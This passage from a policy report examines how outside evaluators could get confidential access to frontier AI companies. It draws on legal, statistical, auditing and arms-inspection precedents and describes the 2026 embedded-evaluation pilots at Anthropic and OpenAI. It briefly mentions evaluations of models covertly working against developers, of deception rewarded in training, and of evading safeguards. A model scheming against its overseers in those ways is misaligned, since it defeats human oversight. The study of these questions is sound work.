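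The court made Samsung and the firm pay Nokia and Apple a total of about $2 million. Judge Paul Grewal wrote that "confidential information remains confidential because counsel and clients alike follow court orders" (quoted in Fortune, 2014). A locked room would not have prevented the leak, which involved licence terms rather than source code and happened through a badly edited report. An AI evaluator's report could reveal a training method in the same way. The victims did not notice the breach for 14 months, and it might never have come to light if the executive had kept quiet.

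### Research centres for official statistics

Statistics offices hold tax records, business surveys and other data that researchers want to study and that the law keeps confidential. Many of them run secure research centres for this purpose. Researchers used to work at terminals in a guarded room. Some centres now let them log in from approved places, but the data stay on the centre's servers and nobody can download them. In the early 2000s Felix Ritchie and colleagues at Britain's Office for National Statistics organised the controls into what became known as the Five Safes:

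- **Safe people:** researchers take training and get accreditation. In the United States, outsiders who use Census Bureau data swear the same lifelong oath of secrecy as its staff.
- **Safe projects:** a panel decides whether the research is lawful and useful to the public.
- **Safe settings:** the room or remote connection prevents people from copying data.
- **Safe data:** staff remove names and any other details that the project doesn't need.
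- **Safe outputs:** staff check every table and chart before it leaves.

The idea is to judge the five together. A centre can offer more detailed data in a stricter setting, or allow a looser setting if it has removed most of the risk from the data.

Output checking is difficult because figures that are safe to release separately can reveal a secret when combined. A common rule is that every published figure must describe at least ten people or firms. Suppose a researcher asks for the average turnover of 11 firms in a town, which is £5 million, and then for the average of the ten that aren't breweries, which is £4.2 million. Both figures pass the rule. But the 11 firms have a total turnover of £55 million and the ten have £42 million, so the only brewery must have a turnover of £13 million. Checkers therefore need to keep track of what they have already released, as would an AI company that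 gave a researcher hidden vectors one day and scores the next.

These centres have supported much research, including studies of how the minimum wage affects pay and jobs in Britain. Their staff check whether a table could expose a person or a firm, but have no say in whether its conclusions are welcome. The same arrangement would suit AI evaluations, but a statistics office can accept it more easily than an AI company can, because a study of wages seldom embarrasses the office that collected the data, while a study of a company's model may well embarrass the company.

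Few breach figures are published, and no count covers all the centres. People who run them tend to describe known incidents as mistakes by honest researchers, such as taking out a result before anyone has checked it. Researchers also have a strong reason to follow the rules, because a centre can cut off their access and sometimes their whole university's. An evaluation group that depended on a few AI companies for its work would feel similar pressure, but the companies could also use that pressure to discourage criticism.

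### Managed access in weapons inspection

Weapons inspectors visit places whose owners may have legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another. The host can then use managed access, which means limiting what the inspectors see. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors pick a sample of rooms instead of opening all of them. In exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If the host conceals something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation.

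No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for such inspections have been tried only in exercises. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, has made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. Its inspectors can bring their own instrument for analysing samples, with software that has a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals. In this mode, the inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present without seeing the ingredients of a commercial product.

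The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design is a commercial secret and could help someone build a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries with such plants agreed with the IAEA on short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. The operator must admit inspectors within two hours, which is too little time to rebuild the pipework and hide the production of weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors can check the pipework without learning how a centrifuge works inside. In 2004 Brazil went further and put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the IAEA negotiated for months before accepting an arrangement that left the machines partly hidden.

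Inspectors have made important discoveries under these rules. In 1992 the IAEA analysed swabs from a North Korean laboratory and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors could do this without an operator's secrets, but they had to take samples away for analysis.

Inspectors have also been involved in leaks. In 2020 an OPCW investigation found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over an inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, though the dispute concerned the inquiry's findings rather than a company's secrets. A more damaging case involved United Nations inspectors in Iraq. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment among the inspectors' systems without the UN agency's knowledge. A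 host that insists on examining visitors' tools may therefore have good reason to be careful, although it may also be obstructing them.

### How the terms differ

| | Who pays for and appoints the reviewers | Whether the owner can refuse | Whose tools they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's centre | Huawei paid; GCHQ led senior appointments and staff needed government clearance | It was a voluntary agreement, but Huawei wanted to keep its British customers | The centre built many of its own |
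| Source code in court | Each side pays its own expert; the owner can object | Not after a court orders access | The owner's computer; the parties argue over the rest |
| Statistics centres | Universities and research funders pay; the office accredits researchers | Yes, project by project | Software on the centre's servers, plus the researcher's code |
| Weapons inspection | Member states fund the agency, which hires inspectors; a state can reject individuals | Not for inspections under the treaty, though it can conceal some things | Approved equipment that the host can examine |

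The Huawei case suggests that a company can pay for reviewers without getting a lenient review, provided someone else controls the key appointments and publishes the results. But the arrangement still depended on Huawei's goodwill, which caused problems. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the review centre would examine, and the oversight board objected repeatedly in its report. Huawei was also late in meeting six of the nine hardware requests that year, though the board found that this had not hampered the work.

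An owner who is compelled to give access cannot refuse, but can still make the access less useful. The New Jersey prosecutors told the court they were willing to let a defence expert see the code, and the dispute was over terms the expert considered unworkable. European law already compels some access. Tlaie and Farrell point to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo audits that include access to source code and relevant data.

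Reviewers could learn much more when they had tools. The centre's staff reverse-engineered parts of Huawei's build process to find the causes of its problems, and the IAEA used swabs to find what North Korea had left out of its declaration. A reviewer who can only read the text has to trust that the product behaves as described.

### How much a clean record proves

A record with no leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a leak enters the record only if someone discovers it. Suppose leaks happen at random, r times a year on average, and people discover a share d of them. The chance of a clean record after T years is

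P(no recorded leaks) = e^(−r × d × T)

A secure centre that ran for ten years without a recorded leak could still have had a fairly high leak rate. If every leak came to light, a rate of 0.3 a year would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. If only one leak in five came to light, a rate of 1.5 a year, or 15 leaks over the decade, would produce a clean record just as often. These rates are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true number of leaks could well be zero.

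Some kinds of leaks are probably more likely to be discovered than others. Stolen source code may turn up in a competitor's product, where an expert can recognise it. Know-how is much harder to trace, because a rival's engineers who hear that a training method works can try it themselves, and the result will look like their own research. Publicly known breaches therefore probably underrepresent cases in which people passed on what they remembered.

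Of the controls described here, only concealment does much to limit what visitors can remember, because it keeps them from seeing the secret during the visit. A patent bar limits one later use of what they learn. Vetting and oaths may make visitors less likely to talk, but an honest expert who changes jobs can still use an idea without realising where it came from.

### What would change at an AI company

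Written records would be the simplest part to move. An evaluator could read training logs or internal test results in a room much like the one for source code. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists a clean room among its options for auditors who need sensitive information, along with tiered access and time limits.

Experiments need far more equipment than reading code does. An isolated computer that can display 170,000 lines of code can't run a model with a trillion weights, and the vLLM-Lens test on a model of that size used 16 specialised processors. The room would need a connection to the company's servers, so its terminals couldn't be fully isolated, but the company could still cut them off from the internet and limit what leaves its internal network. The company would also control how much computing power the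 visitors got. A five-day wait for processors would use up a quarter of a 20-day evaluation, so delays would matter more than late hardware did at a permanent centre like Huawei's.

Evaluators also want to bring software they have written and tested elsewhere. A useful precedent is the OPCW's approach to equipment, which is to agree on a list of approved tools, let the host examine them, and reuse them on later visits. This could work well for standard probes and test programs. It would suit exploratory research less well, because evaluators often rewrite their code after seeing a result, and each new version would be unapproved.

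Longer visits also expose more secrets. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. AI evaluators need weeks to try an experiment, find out why it failed and try again, and in that time they will overhear conversations and learn which methods the company's staff prefer. Huawei's centre in Banbury kept a vetted, permanent team on Huawei's products instead of relying on short visits. Some AI companies have begun to host evaluators for longer periods, but an evaluator who moves between rival developers could carry secrets from one to another, a risk the Banbury staff did not pose while they worked there.

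Managed access would help where the secret and the safety question are separate. A company could hide product plans, customer names and the details of unrelated models without weakening a test for dangerous abilities. It would help much less if the evaluators wanted to know whether training had rewarded a model for deceiving people, because the reward signals that could answer that question are part of the training method the company most wants to protect. Hiding them would remove the evidence the evaluators need, just as covering the pipework would in an inspection of an enrichment plant. The company could borrow the rule for exceptional cases and show the reward signals to a single evaluator, but colleagues and readers would then have to rely on that person's judgement.

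## What can contracts and the law prevent or repair?

An evaluator who has seen how a company rewards its models in training will still know it after the evaluation ends. The company therefore depends on the evaluator's promise of secrecy, and on what a court or a professional body would do if the evaluator broke it.

### Sharing a secret without losing it

Under trade secret law, owners can share a secret with people who agree to protect it and still keep their rights. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Directive 2016/943, both from 2016, require owners to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a confidentiality agreement with everyone who sees it is a standard step. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights when they disclose a secret to people with no obligation to protect it.

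The steps a company takes to protect a trade secret don't have to be perfect. Rockwell, which made printing presses, lent machine shops drawings of the parts they made for it. The shops were supposed to keep the drawings confidential, but many copies never came back. A trial judge ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret. In 1991 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, partly because tighter control would have had its own costs, which a reasonable owner may weigh. An AI company that shows training records to a few evaluators in a locked room takes much more care than Rockwell did.

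Many confidentiality agreements last for a fixed number of years, and some American courts have refused to protect secrets that an owner shared under an agreement that later expired. The agreement should therefore require researchers to keep the information confidential for as long as it remains secret.

Under both laws, a person who owes a duty of secrecy misappropriates a secret by disclosing it or using it without permission, even if they obtained it honestly. A rival that uses the secret is also liable if it knew, or should have known, that the information came from such a breach.

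### The evaluator's contract

The public seldom sees the contracts between AI companies and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as bespoke and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Still, the main clauses are familiar from other industries.

The confidentiality clause defines what counts as secret. A definition that covers everything the evaluator learns protects the company most, but it also covers every finding. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to limit the scope of these clauses. It would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Most confidentiality clauses exclude facts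 that are already public and anything the evaluator knew beforehand. Without the exclusion for prior knowledge, an evaluator that brought its own testing method into the company might have trouble using it elsewhere.

A permitted-use clause lets the evaluator use the information only for the assessment. It covers breaches that involve no disclosure, such as an evaluator using one company's monitoring technique while advising another.

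Limits on working for rivals are harder to enforce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor, and suggests that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move at once. It cites two American precedents: certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar wait before taking top financial jobs at a client. But both rules cover only jobs at the institution being examined. They guard against leniency towards a future employer, but don't stop anyone from taking the institution's secrets to a competitor.

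California law is a further obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The state voids almost any contract that keeps a person out of a lawful job. A clause that binds the evaluation organisation might survive, because California courts allow reasonable restraints between businesses. Its staff could still resign and join a rival the next day, though their duty of secrecy would continue.

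Contracts usually require evaluators to return or destroy material when the work ends. Compliance is easy to check if the evaluators used only company laptops. Notes are harder to handle because an evaluator may need them later to defend a disputed finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow, in which a third party holds the notes.

The liability clause sets how much an evaluator would owe for a breach. A company might want unlimited liability, as Cybergenetics did when it offered to show its DNA software to a defence expert. A careful evaluator would probably refuse, since even an honest mistake could bankrupt it. An obvious compromise is to cap liability except for deliberate leaks.

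A contract can't override a court order to disclose information. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. But a contract can require the evaluator to warn the company of such an order and ask the court for confidential treatment.

American law also protects some whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, but it doesn't cover telling a newspaper or warning about a danger that breaks no law. The European directive is broader and covers people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the public interest. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to manage serious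 risks, but not visiting evaluators. Where these laws don't protect an evaluator, a contract could name an authority that the evaluator may always contact.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also raises the possibility of exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes. A redaction clause can already keep a training method out of a report. An exit clause mainly adds the power to suppress the rest of the report, so an evaluator has good reason to refuse one.

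### What a court can do after a leak

A company that discovers a breach can ask a court for an injunction ordering people to stop using or disclosing the secret. It can also claim damages for its own loss and for the other side's unjust gain. American courts can award up to twice that amount in additional damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

Judges can also act on a threatened leak, but a company rarely has evidence of one in advance, and no court order can make a person forget what they know. Under American law, judges may not stop someone from taking a new job. They may set conditions on it, but only based on evidence of a threatened leak, not merely on what the person knows.

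Courts handle trade secret claims best when the owner can identify the files that were taken. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer at Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left and started a company that Uber bought. The project, by then called Waymo, got an important clue by luck when a supplier copied Waymo on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Waymo sued in February 2017 and settled a year later for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

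Uber could afford to pay, and a small non-profit evaluator couldn't. If d is the share of leaks that the company can discover and prove, and A is the most the evaluator can pay, then for a loss larger than A

average recovery per leak ≤ d × A

Suppose a leak costs the company $1 billion, the evaluator has $20 million, and the company can prove one leak in five. The company will recover at most $4 million on average, or 0.4% of its loss. Liability is almost worthless as compensation here, but it may still be a strong deterrent because the evaluator could lose everything it has. It deters much less if the leaker is an employee who has already left the evaluator.

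### What auditors have to lose

Financial auditors see a company's profits before investors do, as well as its forecasts and merger plans, and the largest firms audit competing companies at the same time. Besides their contracts, clients are protected by the American accountancy profession's code, which forbids members to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena. State boards can also take away an accountant's licence. A board can do this without calculating how much the client lost, and the penalty affects even an accountant who can't pay damages.

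The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt mainly with auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen had earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and had approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The act banned auditors from doing many kinds of side work for their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has a similar rule that AI evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

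Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing. Only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive information, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Evaluators have no salary or shares to lose at the company, so these measures would supply some of the missing incentive to protect its secrets.

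Professional discipline has not prevented all leaks in auditing. In 2015 Brian Sweet left the oversight board to join the audit firm KPMG and took confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Others passed on later lists, and KPMG staff used them to improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ran for about two years, until someone at KPMG reported it. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating in training exams. An AI company that obtained an evaluator's test questions could similarly prepare a model for the test.

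*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that few organisations can evaluate AI systems. If an oversight body barred one, several companies might lose their only suitable evaluator, so the body would be tempted to let a careless organisation carry on. Barring individuals would be less disruptive. Most complaints would come from the companies being evaluated, so the body would also have to recognise when a complaint was really a response to an unfavourable report.

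### Access under the Digital Services Act

All these arrangements assume that a company has agreed to let someone in. The EU's Digital Services Act compels access to some of the internal data of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For internal data they need a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to make the request. This second route opened on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reported. Article 40 of the act sets out the procedure:

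1. The researcher applies to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish coordinator's guide, lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must promise to publish their results free of charge.
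2. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision, wherever the researcher applied, according to European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. For many of the large American platforms this is the Irish regulator. If it approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and the form of access.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, trade secrets in particular. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
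4. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days. The detailed rules also provide for mediation, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary.

The coordinator can require a confidentiality agreement or an encrypted transfer, or keep the data in a secure environment like a statistics office's research centre. The act's preamble says that a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs, so a trade secret is a reason to change the form of access rather than refuse it. The coordinator's role is very similar to that of the adjudicator Casper and colleagues proposed for disputes between AI companies and auditors.

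The first results were poor. According to an EU official cited in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. No secrets had leaked through the procedure, because no data had been shared. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary that draws on an 18-month pilot, blames misaligned incentives, the platforms' great advantage over universities in resources and information, and practical bottlenecks. The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering preselected datasets that are aggregated and anonymised.

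The EU can punish platforms that obstruct researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting access to public data. But a fine comes years after the research should have started.

These rules will soon cover an AI company. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI must meet the extra duties by the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The label is odd, but the act has no category for AI platforms, as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) explains. A university team could, for example, use Article 40 to request internal data on how ChatGPT affects teenagers. It is much less clear that a model's activations would count as data, and a model that OpenAI uses only internally isn't part of the service.

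### The AI Act's own powers

The EU's AI Act is better suited to examining models, but it gives the power to a regulator. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company complies with the law, if its documents don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

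Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the act, including those experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they have finished. The article includes the exceptions in the trade secrets directive, such as the one for revealing wrongdoing.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The amendment left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in place. The Commission could start using its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so there is little record of their use.

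Article 92 gives outside researchers only an indirect route to access. The AI Office chooses the models and the questions, and an expert who works for it has no right to publish what they find. This route may still suit the most sensitive material, because the company can't choose the evaluator or edit the conclusions that reach the regulator.

### What American states let companies leave out

California and New York have focused on making companies publish information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep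 the unredacted text for five years.

The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each, and under the five-year rule the redacted text should still exist. But readers can't easily tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid a training method or an embarrassing test result, so they have little basis for a complaint. Developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

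New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also let developers redact trade secrets from the published document, but the attorney general could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

Neither state requires a company to give an evaluator access. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

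### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Many researchers study released models without any agreement beyond the ordinary terms of use, and those terms may forbid their work. Tricking a model into giving dangerous advice can get a researcher's account banned or lead to a lawsuit. NTIA listed claims over copyright, breach of contract and circumvention of technical controls among the risks to researchers. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly.

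Researchers' fear of lawsuits is reasonable. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X mainly claimed that the group had broken the platform's terms of use by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was punishing the group for its speech. By then the group had spent months defending itself, and a smaller one might have withdrawn its report.

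A safe harbour can also protect people it shouldn't. Someone who runs thousands of accounts to copy a model's abilities could claim to be doing research. If the protection covers everything done in good faith, a company or member of the public harmed by a careless auditor might also have no remedy. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose narrow safe harbours that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, and that avoid this gap in liability. For instance, the law could protect a researcher who uses one registered account and reports dangerous findings privately first, but not one who collects millions of answers.

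The AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators inside a company have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A safe harbour for them would have to leave the company free to sue over a real leak. The difficult cases are reports that contain both a valid criticism and a detail the company considers secret. An independent referee could rule on the detail before publication, which would be quicker than a court case afterwards.

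### Evaluators required by law

The strongest proposal would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it among five principles for American legislation. The law would give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

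Amodei mainly argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, however careful the others are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that under a voluntary system, a company that gives outside researchers access takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. Requiring all companies to give access would remove that disadvantage. It would also free evaluators from having to please a company to be invited back, provided that someone else chose and paid them.

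Critics object to who is making the proposal as well as to regulation itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfriendly reception outside the company. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

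Some supporters of embedded evaluation worry that a legal right of entry could achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may have little effect if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. A company might deny access to its reward signals by arguing that the words "safety practices and risk controls" don't cover them.

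The US Constitution also limits what such a law could make public. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A law that lets evaluators see secrets under a duty of confidence would be easier to defend than one that lets them publish those secrets.

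Evaluators' duty of confidentiality would need penalties to enforce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They are federal employees, who commit a crime and lose their jobs if they disclose a trade secret without authority. The criminal law on trade secret theft covers private evaluators, but prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. An evaluator who carelessly revealed a secret at a conference probably couldn't be convicted under it. Congress could extend the rule for federal employees to private evaluators, but without a clear exception for reporting danger, it might also deter them from warning anyone.

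## What has happened where evaluators work inside AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outside evaluators work in their offices. These arrangements combine all three kinds of control, because the evaluators work on the company's premises, use its computers and have signed its terms.

Government testers had come earlier, with narrower access. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with both institutes and gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. No leak from either institute is widely known. But people who test a model without seeing the company's training records learn little about how it was made, so they have less to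 leak.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals followed. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

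President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies made a broader and weaker pledge on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the accord's standards as voluntary and lists independent audits among them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Anthropic also signed. In Axios, Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

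According to Anthropic, the companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep this pledge by sending an auditor a finished model for a week. Amodei and Altman had promised much more, which matters for judging what OpenAI did next.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedding partner on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) promised evaluators "access comparable to an employee's" and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see. Accenture, a large consultancy, sells services built on Anthropic's models, which fits awkwardly with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business with the company under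 assessment. It also does business with Anthropic's rivals, which creates more ways for trade secrets to leak.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is better documented. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

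The company laptops help protect secrets because the files stay on the company's systems, where its security staff can see who opened what and can cut off access the same day. METR never has to store the material on its own network. But the offer of open conversation makes secrets harder to protect, because no software controls what six people hear over several months of meetings and lunches.

METR also gained access to information that a competitor would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary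 committee that the removed information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Unlike the early enclave trial with GPT-2, which protected nothing of value, this assessment gave METR's staff information that Anthropic won't show to a committee of Parliament.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank examiners get their authority from the law, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges raises this as a problem for independence, but it is also a problem for secrecy, since people who share a workplace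 with a rival's employees have many chances to reveal something by accident. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was also in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

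OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with three organisations that evaluate AI models (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and with Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, versions of a model saved during training, and conversations with staff.

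Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's own announcement give further terms.

| Assessor | People and time | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, versions from during training, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and staff who can explain them |
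| Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | A first phase limited to one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning text; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

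Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the run, subject to the agreed limits on access and resources.

Goodfire's researchers will study the inside of a closed model, which Charnock and colleagues had found no external evaluator doing. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The project shows that a company will let outsiders examine a model's internals when it expects to benefit from the answers. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would allow the same examination by someone looking for grounds to criticise it.

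The terms for Transluce are the clearest example of how the three layers fit together. Transluce staff work on site, on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can run some of its own tools on the models, which the experts in the source-code cases often could not do. If the two sides disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees the company.

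### Whether OpenAI's access is "employee-level"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is plausible, and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. Apollo Research asked for "employee-equivalent access" in September, and the access it received in November came with "scoped rules of access".

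EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

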